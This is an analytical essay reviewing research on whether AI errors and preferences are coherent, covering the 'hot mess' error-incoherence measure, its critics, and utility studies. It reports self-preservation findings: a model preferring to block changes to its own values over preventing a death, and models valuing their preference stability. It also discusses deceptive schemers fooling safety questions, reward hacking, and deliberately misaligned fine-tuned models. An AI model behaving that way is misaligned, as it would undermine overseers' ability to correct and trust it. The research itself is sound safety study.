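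Human inconsistency hasn't prevented deliberate destruction either. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox no longer existed in nature, after a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. The governments involved had many conflicting goals, but they acted coherently enough to eradicate the disease.

The parody's author suggests that the essay could make a weaker claim, that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power alone would imply. That is plausible, but it is only useful if someone can say how much less dangerous. The essay's formula, total capability times the coherent share, is a start, and Sohl-Dickstein concedes that the product may rise even while the share falls.

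| | Total capability | Coherent share | Applied to the goal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Stronger agent | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| Stronger agent, share at break-even | 100 | 0.08 | 8 | 92 |

In this example, the stronger agent is much less coherent but applies nearly four times as much capability to its goal, because its total capability is 10 times larger and its coherent share is about 2.7 times smaller. The share would have to fall to 0.08 to cancel out the increase in total capability. In general, the capability applied to the goal rises whenever total capability grows by a larger factor than the coherent share shrinks.

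The last column matters for accidents. The formula doesn't determine what happens to capability that an agent doesn't apply coherently, and much of it might go unused or cancel itself out. But if the same fraction of it caused accidents for both agents, the stronger agent would cause 35 times as much accidental damage as the weaker one, and it would also be better at pursuing its goal.

The survey collected only rankings, so it can't show whether greater capability outweighs lower coherence. An agent ranked higher for intelligence and lower for coherence could have a coherent share of 0.3 or 0.05. With 100 units of total capability, it would apply 30 units to its goal in the first case and 5 in the second, and the rankings would be the same. Raters were also told to disregard how effectively an entity uses its intelligence when ranking intelligence, so that ranking deliberately leaves out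 the product of capability and coherent share.

Another commenter proposed replacing "intelligence" in the usual arguments for AI risk with "general competence", meaning intelligence multiplied by coherence, and thought the arguments would then survive. Developers want systems that get things done, so training and competition favor general competence. A brilliant system that keeps undermining itself will lose customers to a slightly less intelligent one that finishes the job. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will become a hot mess in every respect, but it is weaker evidence of coherence across tasks, which neither training on single tasks nor satisfied customers would reward.

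### What would have to be measured

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure both factors, on scales that allow them to be multiplied, in a series of increasingly capable systems. They could, for example, divide a long project into 20 steps and test a model on each step separately, giving it everything it needs for that step. If the model succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should complete the whole project about 82 percent of the time. If it completes only 40 percent, it is losing about half of its potential successes when it has to manage the whole project by itself. Repeating the test on stronger models, with harder steps, would show whether the loss grows faster than their ability.

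This would measure coherence within a task, for a goal the researchers assigned. To learn whether a system has persistent goals of its own, they would also need to change the context between tasks and check whether it still works toward the same outcome.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring intelligence and coherence separately. He would measure intelligence by a model's number of parameters or the computing power used to train it, an animal's brain size relative to its body, and a person's IQ. For a model's coherence, he would test how much its performance varies with small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. For an organism or institution, he would estimate how much of a limiting resource, such as food, time or money, goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the institution's mission.

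The last measure depends on contestable decisions, as he admits, such as whether a young animal's play counts as learning, whether a courtship display counts as reproduction, and whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission. A charity that spent a third of its income on fundraising could score 0.67 or 1, depending on that last decision. The measure could also give a low score to a coherent agent that has several goals. A person who devotes half her time to her children and half to becoming a judge could score low even if she spends every hour as she intends.

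Tests on models avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can set the task and repeat it as often as they like. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues ran such tests and measured incoherence by the variation in models' errors rather than by raters' opinions.

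## Measuring incoherence in the errors of language models

If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, its owner can correct it by subtracting 50. If it reads 50 grams too high as often as 50 grams too low, subtraction won't help, but the average of many weighings will be close to the true weight. Statisticians call the part of an error that recurs bias and the part that changes from one attempt to the next variance. Hägele and colleagues used this distinction to study errors in language models. In their scheme, a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes errors of bias, and an incoherent model, or "hot mess", makes errors of variance.

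### How the score works

When a question has a known right answer, the average error over many attempts splits exactly into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

To get the error-incoherence for a whole test, the researchers add up the variance on every question and divide by the sum of the errors:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The score is 0 if a model gives the same answer on every attempt at a question and some of its answers are wrong. It is 1 if the model's average answer is exactly right, so that all of its error comes from variation around that average.

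The Brier score is one way to measure error on a multiple-choice question. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and that option's target, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If a model simply picks an option, that option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. A right pick therefore scores 0 and a wrong pick scores 2, one point for missing the right option and one for choosing another.

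Suppose two models answer the same four-option question many times. Model X picks the same wrong option in 90 percent of runs and the right one in the other 10 percent. Model Y is right in 97 percent of runs and picks each wrong option in 1 percent.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, right option first | 0.10, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Error | 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 | 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 |
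| Squared bias | 0.90² + 0.90² = 1.62 | 0.03² + 3 × 0.01² = 0.0012 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.0588 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Y's error is a thirtieth of X's, but its incoherence score is almost ten times as high. Hägele and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to know what a model's errors look like regardless of how many it makes. They point out that one model can have a lower error rate but a higher error-incoherence than another.

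But Y's score would hardly change if all its mistakes were the same. If a model is right with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. At a success rate of 97 percent, its score is 0.97, against 0.98 for a model whose mistakes are spread evenly. A high score for an accurate model is therefore poor evidence that its mistakes vary.

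The paper's main multiple-choice results use a different error, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researchers add a trillionth to every probability. A wrong pick then costs about 27.6 and a right pick costs almost nothing. They also form the average prediction by averaging logarithms, which exaggerates whichever answer is more common. Here are both versions for a model that picks one option per run and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong:

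| Success rate | Error-incoherence, Brier | Error-incoherence, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 97% | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At 60 percent accuracy, this model makes the same mistake in four runs out of ten, yet the logarithmic version attributes almost none of its error to bias. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues make the same criticism in an October 2026 follow-up, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, noting that once the most common answer is the right one, the bias vanishes and the question's score is about 1. The researchers report that the Brier version gave qualitatively similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. Their way of pooling questions also helps, because questions with large errors count for more. If a model behaved like X on one question and like Y on another, its Brier score for the pair would be 0.13.

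The answer format also affects the measured incoherence. The researchers asked the frontier models (the most advanced ones they tested) to give a probability for every option, so that a model could express doubt. Suppose a model has no basis for choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If it picks one at random each time, its average Brier error is 1.0, and half of that is variance. If it gives each option a probability of 50% every time, its error is 0.5, and all of that is bias. The measure therefore counts honest, steady uncertainty as bias, as it does a fixed wrong belief.

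### What the researchers ran

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, all of which can reason at length before answering. The work dates from the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind the current ones.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to every question. For two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they drew ten random sets of worked examples to place before each question and sampled three answers with each set. Their variance therefore mixes random variation with the effect of context. A model that always answers B after five of the sets and always answers C after the other five shows context-bound incoherence, but it gets the same score as a model that tosses a coin between B and C. The researchers also counted separately how often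 answers changed when only the sampling varied and when the examples varied, and for a large portion of GPQA questions the models changed their answer at least once.

They checked whether 30 answers were enough by collecting 100 from o3-mini for each GPQA question and recomputing the scores on random subsets. Scores for the whole test stabilized with about 30 answers, but scores for single questions did not necessarily. A model like Y would make no mistakes in 30 runs about 40 percent of the time, and the question would then add nothing to either sum.

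The coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) tries to fix each problem, and several unit tests check the result. The researchers recorded which unit tests passed in each of 30 runs. A unit test that passes in 70 percent of runs has an error of 0.30, a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 0.70. Once again, the error-incoherence of a single item equals its success rate.

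They also used a set of safety questions about topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to one's training objective. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave 30 answers to a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options almost from one answer to the next. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. They also asked the questions without options. They converted each free-form answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and measured how widely the lists spread. This format has no agreed right answer, so it gives a variance but no bias, and therefore no share of error due to variance.

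### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for every frontier model. The researchers sorted each test's questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and computed error-incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short coding tasks and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

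Models reason longer about harder questions, so the result could reflect difficulty. One LessWrong commenter thought this made it trivially true, because harder tasks cause more slips while nothing makes consistent misbehavior grow with difficulty, so the share of slips has to rise. The formula doesn't imply this. If slips lower a model's success rate on every question from 90 to 60 percent, its Brier share falls to at most 0.73, even if the wrong answers spread evenly over three options. The share can rise with difficulty if most of the error on the easy questions comes from a few that the model gets wrong every time, so the researchers had to measure whether it does.

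They also tried to remove the effect of difficulty. For each question, they split a model's attempts at the median length into a shorter half and a longer half. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, accuracy was about the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

Another critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation but proposed a different cause. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long chain could end at any of them. Any solver would then show more variance in its long attempts, and the correlation would come from the questions rather than the models. The median split does not rule out this explanation.

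In their other experiment on length, the researchers varied the reasoning budget, a user setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. They raised it from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. It seems more likely that an attempt runs long when the model is already having trouble with the problem. But companies don't publish how their budgets work, so the setting may change more than the length of the reasoning.

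The researchers suspect that larger budgets help because models get better at noticing and undoing mistakes. They tested this by counting the word "Wait" in Qwen3's written reasoning. On GPQA they found no clear relation with error-incoherence, and on MMLU the models that wrote "Wait" more densely on a question made less consistent errors on it. These results don't support the explanation, though counting one word is a crude test.

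### What averaging removes

The researchers next collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. For the imaginary Model Y, averaging 32 runs would cut variance from 0.0588 to 0.0018 and total error from 0.06 to 0.003. It would reduce the imaginary Model X's total error from 1.80 to 1.63.

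Error-incoherence can therefore be read as the fraction of a model's error that would disappear after averaging an unlimited number of attempts. On this reading, a high score sounds better than the label "hot mess" suggests. An operator can remove nearly all of Y's error by averaging repeated answers, but X will keep giving the wrong answer.

This remedy doesn't extend to irreversible actions. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance as averaging does, but they tested only averaging and budgets.

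### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers used the Qwen3 family, which has the same design at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest in the hardest. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the rising trend noisy.

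Suppose a small model is right 90 percent of the time on each of 90 easy questions and always gives the same wrong answer to another ten. Its Brier errors add up to 38, of which 16.2 is variance, a share of 0.43. A larger model is right 99 percent of the time on each of 95 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to the other five. Its errors add up to 11.9, of which 1.9 is variance, a share of 0.16. Most of the larger model's error comes from the five questions it always misses. Some of these misses might be mistakes in the answer key, which the method assumes is perfect. A model that consistently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key will look biased.

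On hard questions, the researchers found that squared bias shrank about as fast as it did on other questions as models grew, but variance shrank much more slowly. If squared bias and variance are equal in one model, and a model ten times larger has 32 percent of that squared bias and 50 percent of that variance, the variance share of the error rises from 0.50 to 0.61, even though total error falls by more than half.

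Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the "Hot Mess" abstract emphasizes these results selectively. By its count, coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, and it notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions.

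One of the researchers replied that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the paper's three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. One of those two is Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of scientists' impressions, and in the other, researchers trained tiny networks on an artificial task. The results are mixed in the third setting, which measures real language models. The researcher's more careful summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on fixed tasks more coherent, fits the evidence better than the abstract does.

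Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the paper's raw data and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency. Four alternative measures of inconsistency also fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. We would expect this if larger models simply make fewer mistakes of both kinds. These results are compatible with the formula, which measures the mix of the two kinds, but the other measures are better for judging whether larger models contradict themselves less.

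### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

The artificial task was meant to show whether a network first learns which goal to pursue or how to pursue it reliably. The researchers used a bowl-shaped function of four variables whose sides are 50 times steeper in one direction than in another. They ran a standard algorithm from 20,000 random starting points and recorded its path as it moved toward the bottom in tiny steps. They then wrote the positions and steps as digits and trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest Qwen3 model.

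After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points, using its own predictions to move toward the minimum. Larger networks ended closer to it. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error. The smallest networks went off course early and stalled, which kept their variance low. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

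The networks always chose their most probable next digit, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. The variance here is in where a network ends up from different starting points. This is closer to sensitivity to context than to random variation between attempts, and it isn't quite the quantity that the paper measures in language models.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a different objection, that the small networks fail because they lack ability. It argues that they are not misaligned in the sense of being inclined toward some other goal, so their bias does not show what a capable system with a bad goal would do. One of the researchers replied that patterns found in toy systems have often held up to very capable models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Scaling laws have held in this way for overall error, but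 it is unknown whether the same is true of the mix of bias and variance. This experiment also could not have produced a network with a bad goal, because the training data always pointed to the right one.

### A technical term with an everyday meaning

Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used as the name of its measure. People outside the field use that word for someone who contradicts himself or can't carry out a plan. One LessWrong commenter recalled a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", which warned researchers against naming a new quantity after a familiar idea and then treating findings about the quantity as findings about the idea.

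The researchers largely accepted this. One of them wrote that a name such as "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and listed two other meanings of coherence that they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. They revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", but the change is incomplete. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, still describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract describes their failures this way. In both abstracts, Hägele and colleagues kept the statement that in several settings larger models "are more incoherent than smaller models".

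*Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability, uses "incoherence" in the opposite sense to Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30 percent, the chance that a train is late if it rains at 50 percent, and the chance that it is late otherwise at 10 percent. The chance of a late train must then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. If the model's answer is 40 percent under every wording of the question, *Latent Coherence* calls the gap incoherence. It uses "instability" for answers that change with the wording. Hägele and colleagues would count a gap that never changes as bias, and a model that erred only in this way would have an error-incoherence of 0.

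### Why optimizers might be rare

The paper offers an argument for why errors should become less consistent over long attempts, but doesn't test it. A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by some rule, perhaps with an element of chance. A language model is one, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose every move serves one fixed objective. Hägele and colleagues write that optimizers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an optimizer, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. They add in their blog post that the number of constraints needed to guarantee steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which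 the system can move. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimizers without considerable effort.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answered with a rebuttal by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training pushes systems toward useful behavior rather than picking them at random, and companies are spending heavily to make models that can solve hard problems over long periods.

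One of the researchers replied that the rebuttal was correct and was the point, since nearly every interesting property takes hard work. He added that companies work on the total error of their systems and make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. His description of their incentives is fair, but his reply concedes most of the argument. If every useful property is equally rare, rarity can't show that a system will learn the right goal before it learns to pursue a goal reliably. A system can also be dangerous without being an exact optimizer. A dart has no chance of hitting an exact point but a fair chance of landing within a centimeter of it, and a system that pursues an outcome fairly well need only be close to an optimizer.

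The paper's second, more practical reason to expect inconsistent errors is that variance builds up along a path unless something corrects it. This argument does not depend on a count of systems, and it fits the finding about length. But an agent that checks its results and starts again would avoid this buildup, and companies have strong reasons to train agents to do so.

### Schemers and badly chosen goals

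Hägele and colleagues conclude, as Sohl-Dickstein did in his essay, that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets absorbed in French poetry while the reactor melts down.

The post's critic gave the example of a model whose variance is one in a thousand and whose bias is one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. The critic asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to human interests. One of the researchers answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because if such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would not be the same across copies of the model or over time. That follows if the model's behavior on the test is a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere, but an average over exam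 questions gives no information about a rare situation that the exam leaves out.

Deceptive schemers, systems that behave well until they can safely do otherwise, are the hardest case. According to the post, the paper assumes them away. The researcher disagreed, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want, so its failures are bias. This is right about the failures once they happen, but until then, a schemer that gives its overseers the answers they want makes no errors on the safety questions, so those questions add nothing to either sum in the formula. Its score would come entirely from ordinary mistakes in chemistry or programming, and could be as high as Y's.

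The commenter who expects schemers to vary little takes a high share of variance in a capable model's errors as a sign that the model is not a schemer. They consider the paper's results extremely weak evidence on this point, but are glad that someone has found a way to study it.

The researchers themselves point to a way in which bias could come back. They split it further:

bias = departure of behavior from the training objective + departure of the training objective from what people intended

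On a multiple-choice exam, the training objective and the intended one are practically the same, so the researchers believe that the second term hardly mattered in their tests. Elsewhere it could be large. Suppose a company rewards a support model for short conversations when it wants solved problems. A weak model will sometimes ramble and sometimes cut customers off. As it improves, its variance and its departures from the training objective shrink toward zero, and it ends up cutting off every customer. The remaining error is all bias, so error-incoherence falls to 0. The researchers worry that the second term would dominate the errors of highly capable models, so they recommend more work on reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was supposed to measure) and badly specified goals.

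Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, overlooks that recommendation when she takes the paper to mean that organizations should prevent accidents instead of constraining misaligned goals. She is concerned about a model that passes its checks and gives consistent answers while those answers gradually move away from the truth. She has a commercial interest, as the founder of a patent-pending method for detecting this drift. She says that splitting errors into bias and variance cannot reveal it, but it can when there is an up-to-date answer key, because bias is a consistent departure from the truth. Her criticism holds when there is no such key, which includes most of the work that businesses give to AI systems. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets and leaves open-ended goals largely unmeasured.

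### Experiments since

Later work has not settled how models fail. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated runs of agents from 11 model families and compared each run with the sequence of tool calls that successful runs tended to share. An agent's path varied most on tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Deviations built up gradually instead of following from one early mistake. On tasks that an agent always failed, it tended to consistently take the wrong path. The results agree with Hägele and colleagues that capable agents deviate at random over long tasks, but repeated failure on a task beyond an agent's ability looks more like bias.

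In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 agent runs, consistent behavior was generally associated with correct answers, except on hard tasks. Models behaved consistently on hard tasks in 61 cases, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, so roughly 36 of the 61 cases were both consistent and wrong.

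Some errors on difficult material are even more regular. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that can process images could follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. So many sequences are possible that two failed runs would rarely agree by chance. Difficult tasks therefore don't always produce varied errors, because a model that relies on a misleading visual cue can make the same mistake every time.

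Graham and colleagues question whether variance is a sign of incoherence. A coherent agent may give different answers because a question has several reasonable readings or because it doesn't care which answer it gives. Either could explain Sonnet 4's switching on the question about being disconnected. To exclude both causes, they wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and let the models respond in any way, including by refusing. They sampled each model 20 times per question. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 responses into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

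They computed the entropy of the grouped responses, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the fraction of responses in each group, and converted it into an effective number of positions, e^H. This number is 1 if all 20 responses agree and about 1.38 if 18 take one position and two take another. The Anthropic and OpenAI models averaged about 1.06 and took the same position in all 20 responses on 71 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model.

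The results were different for models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers make these models by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a narrow set of examples, and use them as stand-ins for dangerous AI. All the ones in this study were made from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The original model gave compatible answers all 20 times it was asked who it was. A version fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to mention Hitler when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's. Graham and colleagues conclude that this model has no coherent Hitler persona and brings him up in almost any setting.

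Some of this incoherence may come from ordinary damage to the models' abilities. The two least coherent of these models also lost 20 and 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. Two other models had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics. When the researchers mixed unrelated, harmless examples into those models' training data, coherence returned to the level of the original model. The researchers describe these trials as few and inconclusive. They also designed the coherence test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim that the frontier models' good scores prove those models are coherent.

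## Whether language models keep their values and goals across contexts

Graham and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times in the same words, so a model could do well on their test and still choose differently when the same choice came up during another task. Researchers have looked for such changes in two ways. Some ask models which outcomes they prefer and check whether the answers stay the same in a different setting. Others give a model a goal and record what it does over dozens of steps.

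### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate how often a model prefers one outcome to the other. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, a program picked the ones whose answers would be most informative.

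The researchers then gave each outcome a utility. Because a model's answers vary, they treated the utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the kayak has a mean of 0.2, the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 79 percent of the time.

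A program can find best-fitting utilities for almost any set of choices, so the test is how well they fit. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately, and those models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

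Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. A model's one-letter answers therefore only partly predict its open-ended answers.

The fitted values implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers add that the same model may deny favoring any country's people if asked directly. If so, the model was inconsistent across contexts even in the study best known for finding coherence.

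Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had reversed, particularly their strong preferences. This recalls Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

*Utility Engineering* tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were asked. The utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the researchers added typos, rephrased the question, relabeled the options or put long software logs before the question. The main experiment, though, averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would look indifferent between them, although its choices would depend entirely on presentation. The paper reports that larger models answered more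 consistently across such variations, so this matters less for the strongest models. A bigger gap is that none of the checks gave the model a different job to do while it was choosing.

### The same choices inside different writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task they gave a model. In four versions, they told it that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script for a vlog (a video diary), and asked it to choose between two options. It could reason for up to 768 tokens as part of the writing task before choosing. A fifth, neutral version had no writing task. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

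One experiment applied the method of *Utility Engineering* to 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own fate, and world events. Because 50 outcomes form only 1,225 pairs, the researchers could ask about every pair ten times in each order and in every context.

The rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it leaves room for a lot of movement. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which for two rankings of n outcomes is

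ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves from one ranking to the other. With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, the squared moves add up to 833, so a typical outcome moves about four places. If the rankings were unrelated, it would move about 20.

On average across the models, 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two of the contexts. Five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change. For any single pair of contexts, 21.9 percent of the ranks differed.

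The researchers also compared exchange rates across the five contexts. An exchange rate is the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with the utility of "no change" set at zero. If saving a life has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the rate is 2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For a typical pair of contexts, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55.

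These ratios exaggerate some changes. If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.3, its exchange rate with everything else triples, even though 0.2 may be a small step compared with the gaps between most outcomes. This probably explains why the highest rate was more than 20 times the lowest for about one pair in ten. The problem should affect comparisons between human lives and large sums of money less, but their rates still varied by a factor of 1.89. A model could therefore value a life at nearly twice as much money in one writing task as in another.

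In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. Changing the writing task significantly changed their choices in 37 percent of the comparisons between contexts. In control tests on one model, Llama 70B, rewording the question produced significant changes in 10 percent of cases, and altering the sampling temperature did so in 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce. Changing the writing task produced significant changes in 37 percent of cases for this model too.

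The changes were systematic. Compared with its own average, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a vlog script and lower in the neutral version. In the experiment on utilities, pairs of contexts that included Reddit produced 39 percent larger changes in rank than other pairs. The neutral version differed from the rest more than any other except Reddit, so a bare question is one more context and doesn't reveal preferences independent of context. *Utility Engineering* relied mainly on such questions.

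### How both findings can hold

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's choices fit a utility function when the questions are always asked in much the same form. Trhlik and colleagues found that some of the utilities change when the question comes up inside a different task. Both findings can be true of an agent that consistently puts one price on an hour of its time in one context and a different price in another.

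The models' broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changes across contexts. In every context, they put saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. The 50 outcomes range from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and the large gaps between them keep the overall correlation between contexts high. Within a single subject, the correlation can be much lower. For outcomes about human life, the two least similar contexts had a correlation of 0.71 on average across the models, and only 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen3.

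This matters for safety because the unstable areas include human life and the model's own fate. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing one death when the context was a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts, so testing it only with news articles would have missed this.

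Trhlik and colleagues also report that context affected the strongest model most. Their results give that claim mixed support:

| Model | Country comparisons that differed significantly (of 60) | Utility ranks that differed significantly | Average change in rank | Highest exchange rate divided by lowest (median pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 15 | 12% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 70B | 22 | 17% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
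| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 18% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of statistically significant differences, but its outcomes moved 2.6 places on average, slightly less than those of the smallest model. Even small shifts are easy to detect in a model that answers the same way nearly every time, so part of its apparent sensitivity to context may come from its consistency within each context. Its exchange rates did vary the most, however. Five models from four companies are too few to conclude that context affects preferences more as models improve, but there is no sign that greater capability removes the effect.

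The study also doesn't separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user wants. A speechwriter who works for a trade union on Monday and an employers' association on Tuesday will choose different lines about pay, even if her own opinion stays the same. A model writing a vlog script likewise has to speak in the user's voice, so it may choose whatever it expects the user to say. If so, its different answers aren't incoherent, because they answer different questions.

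Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that a model with fixed preferences might still write to suit its audience, as a speechwriter does. They leave this possibility to future work, noting that their claim about context holds whatever the cause. That claim is enough for a company that wants to predict what a model will write, but it doesn't show whether a model could pursue one goal across settings. Researchers could test this by giving the model's choices consequences, for example by letting it direct a real donation while it writes. If its donations changed with the writing task, the speechwriter explanation would become much less plausible.

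### Longer answers and pressure from the situation

The length of an answer also seems to matter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, including whether a woman should disclose her health status. Disclosing it fits values such as honesty and courage, and staying silent fits privacy and independence. They asked models for a short decision on each dilemma and used the decisions to estimate how strongly each model favored 301 values. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma in order of importance, and had GPT-4o identify the values in each argument. A value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

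The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families. Fine-tuning the models as assistants improved the match modestly. But choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks, and both scores contain random variation. OLMo, one of the five, ordered values quite differently across ten answers to the same prompt, so its long answers would have matched its decisions poorly even if its values were perfectly stable. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found that small models have the least coherent preferences.

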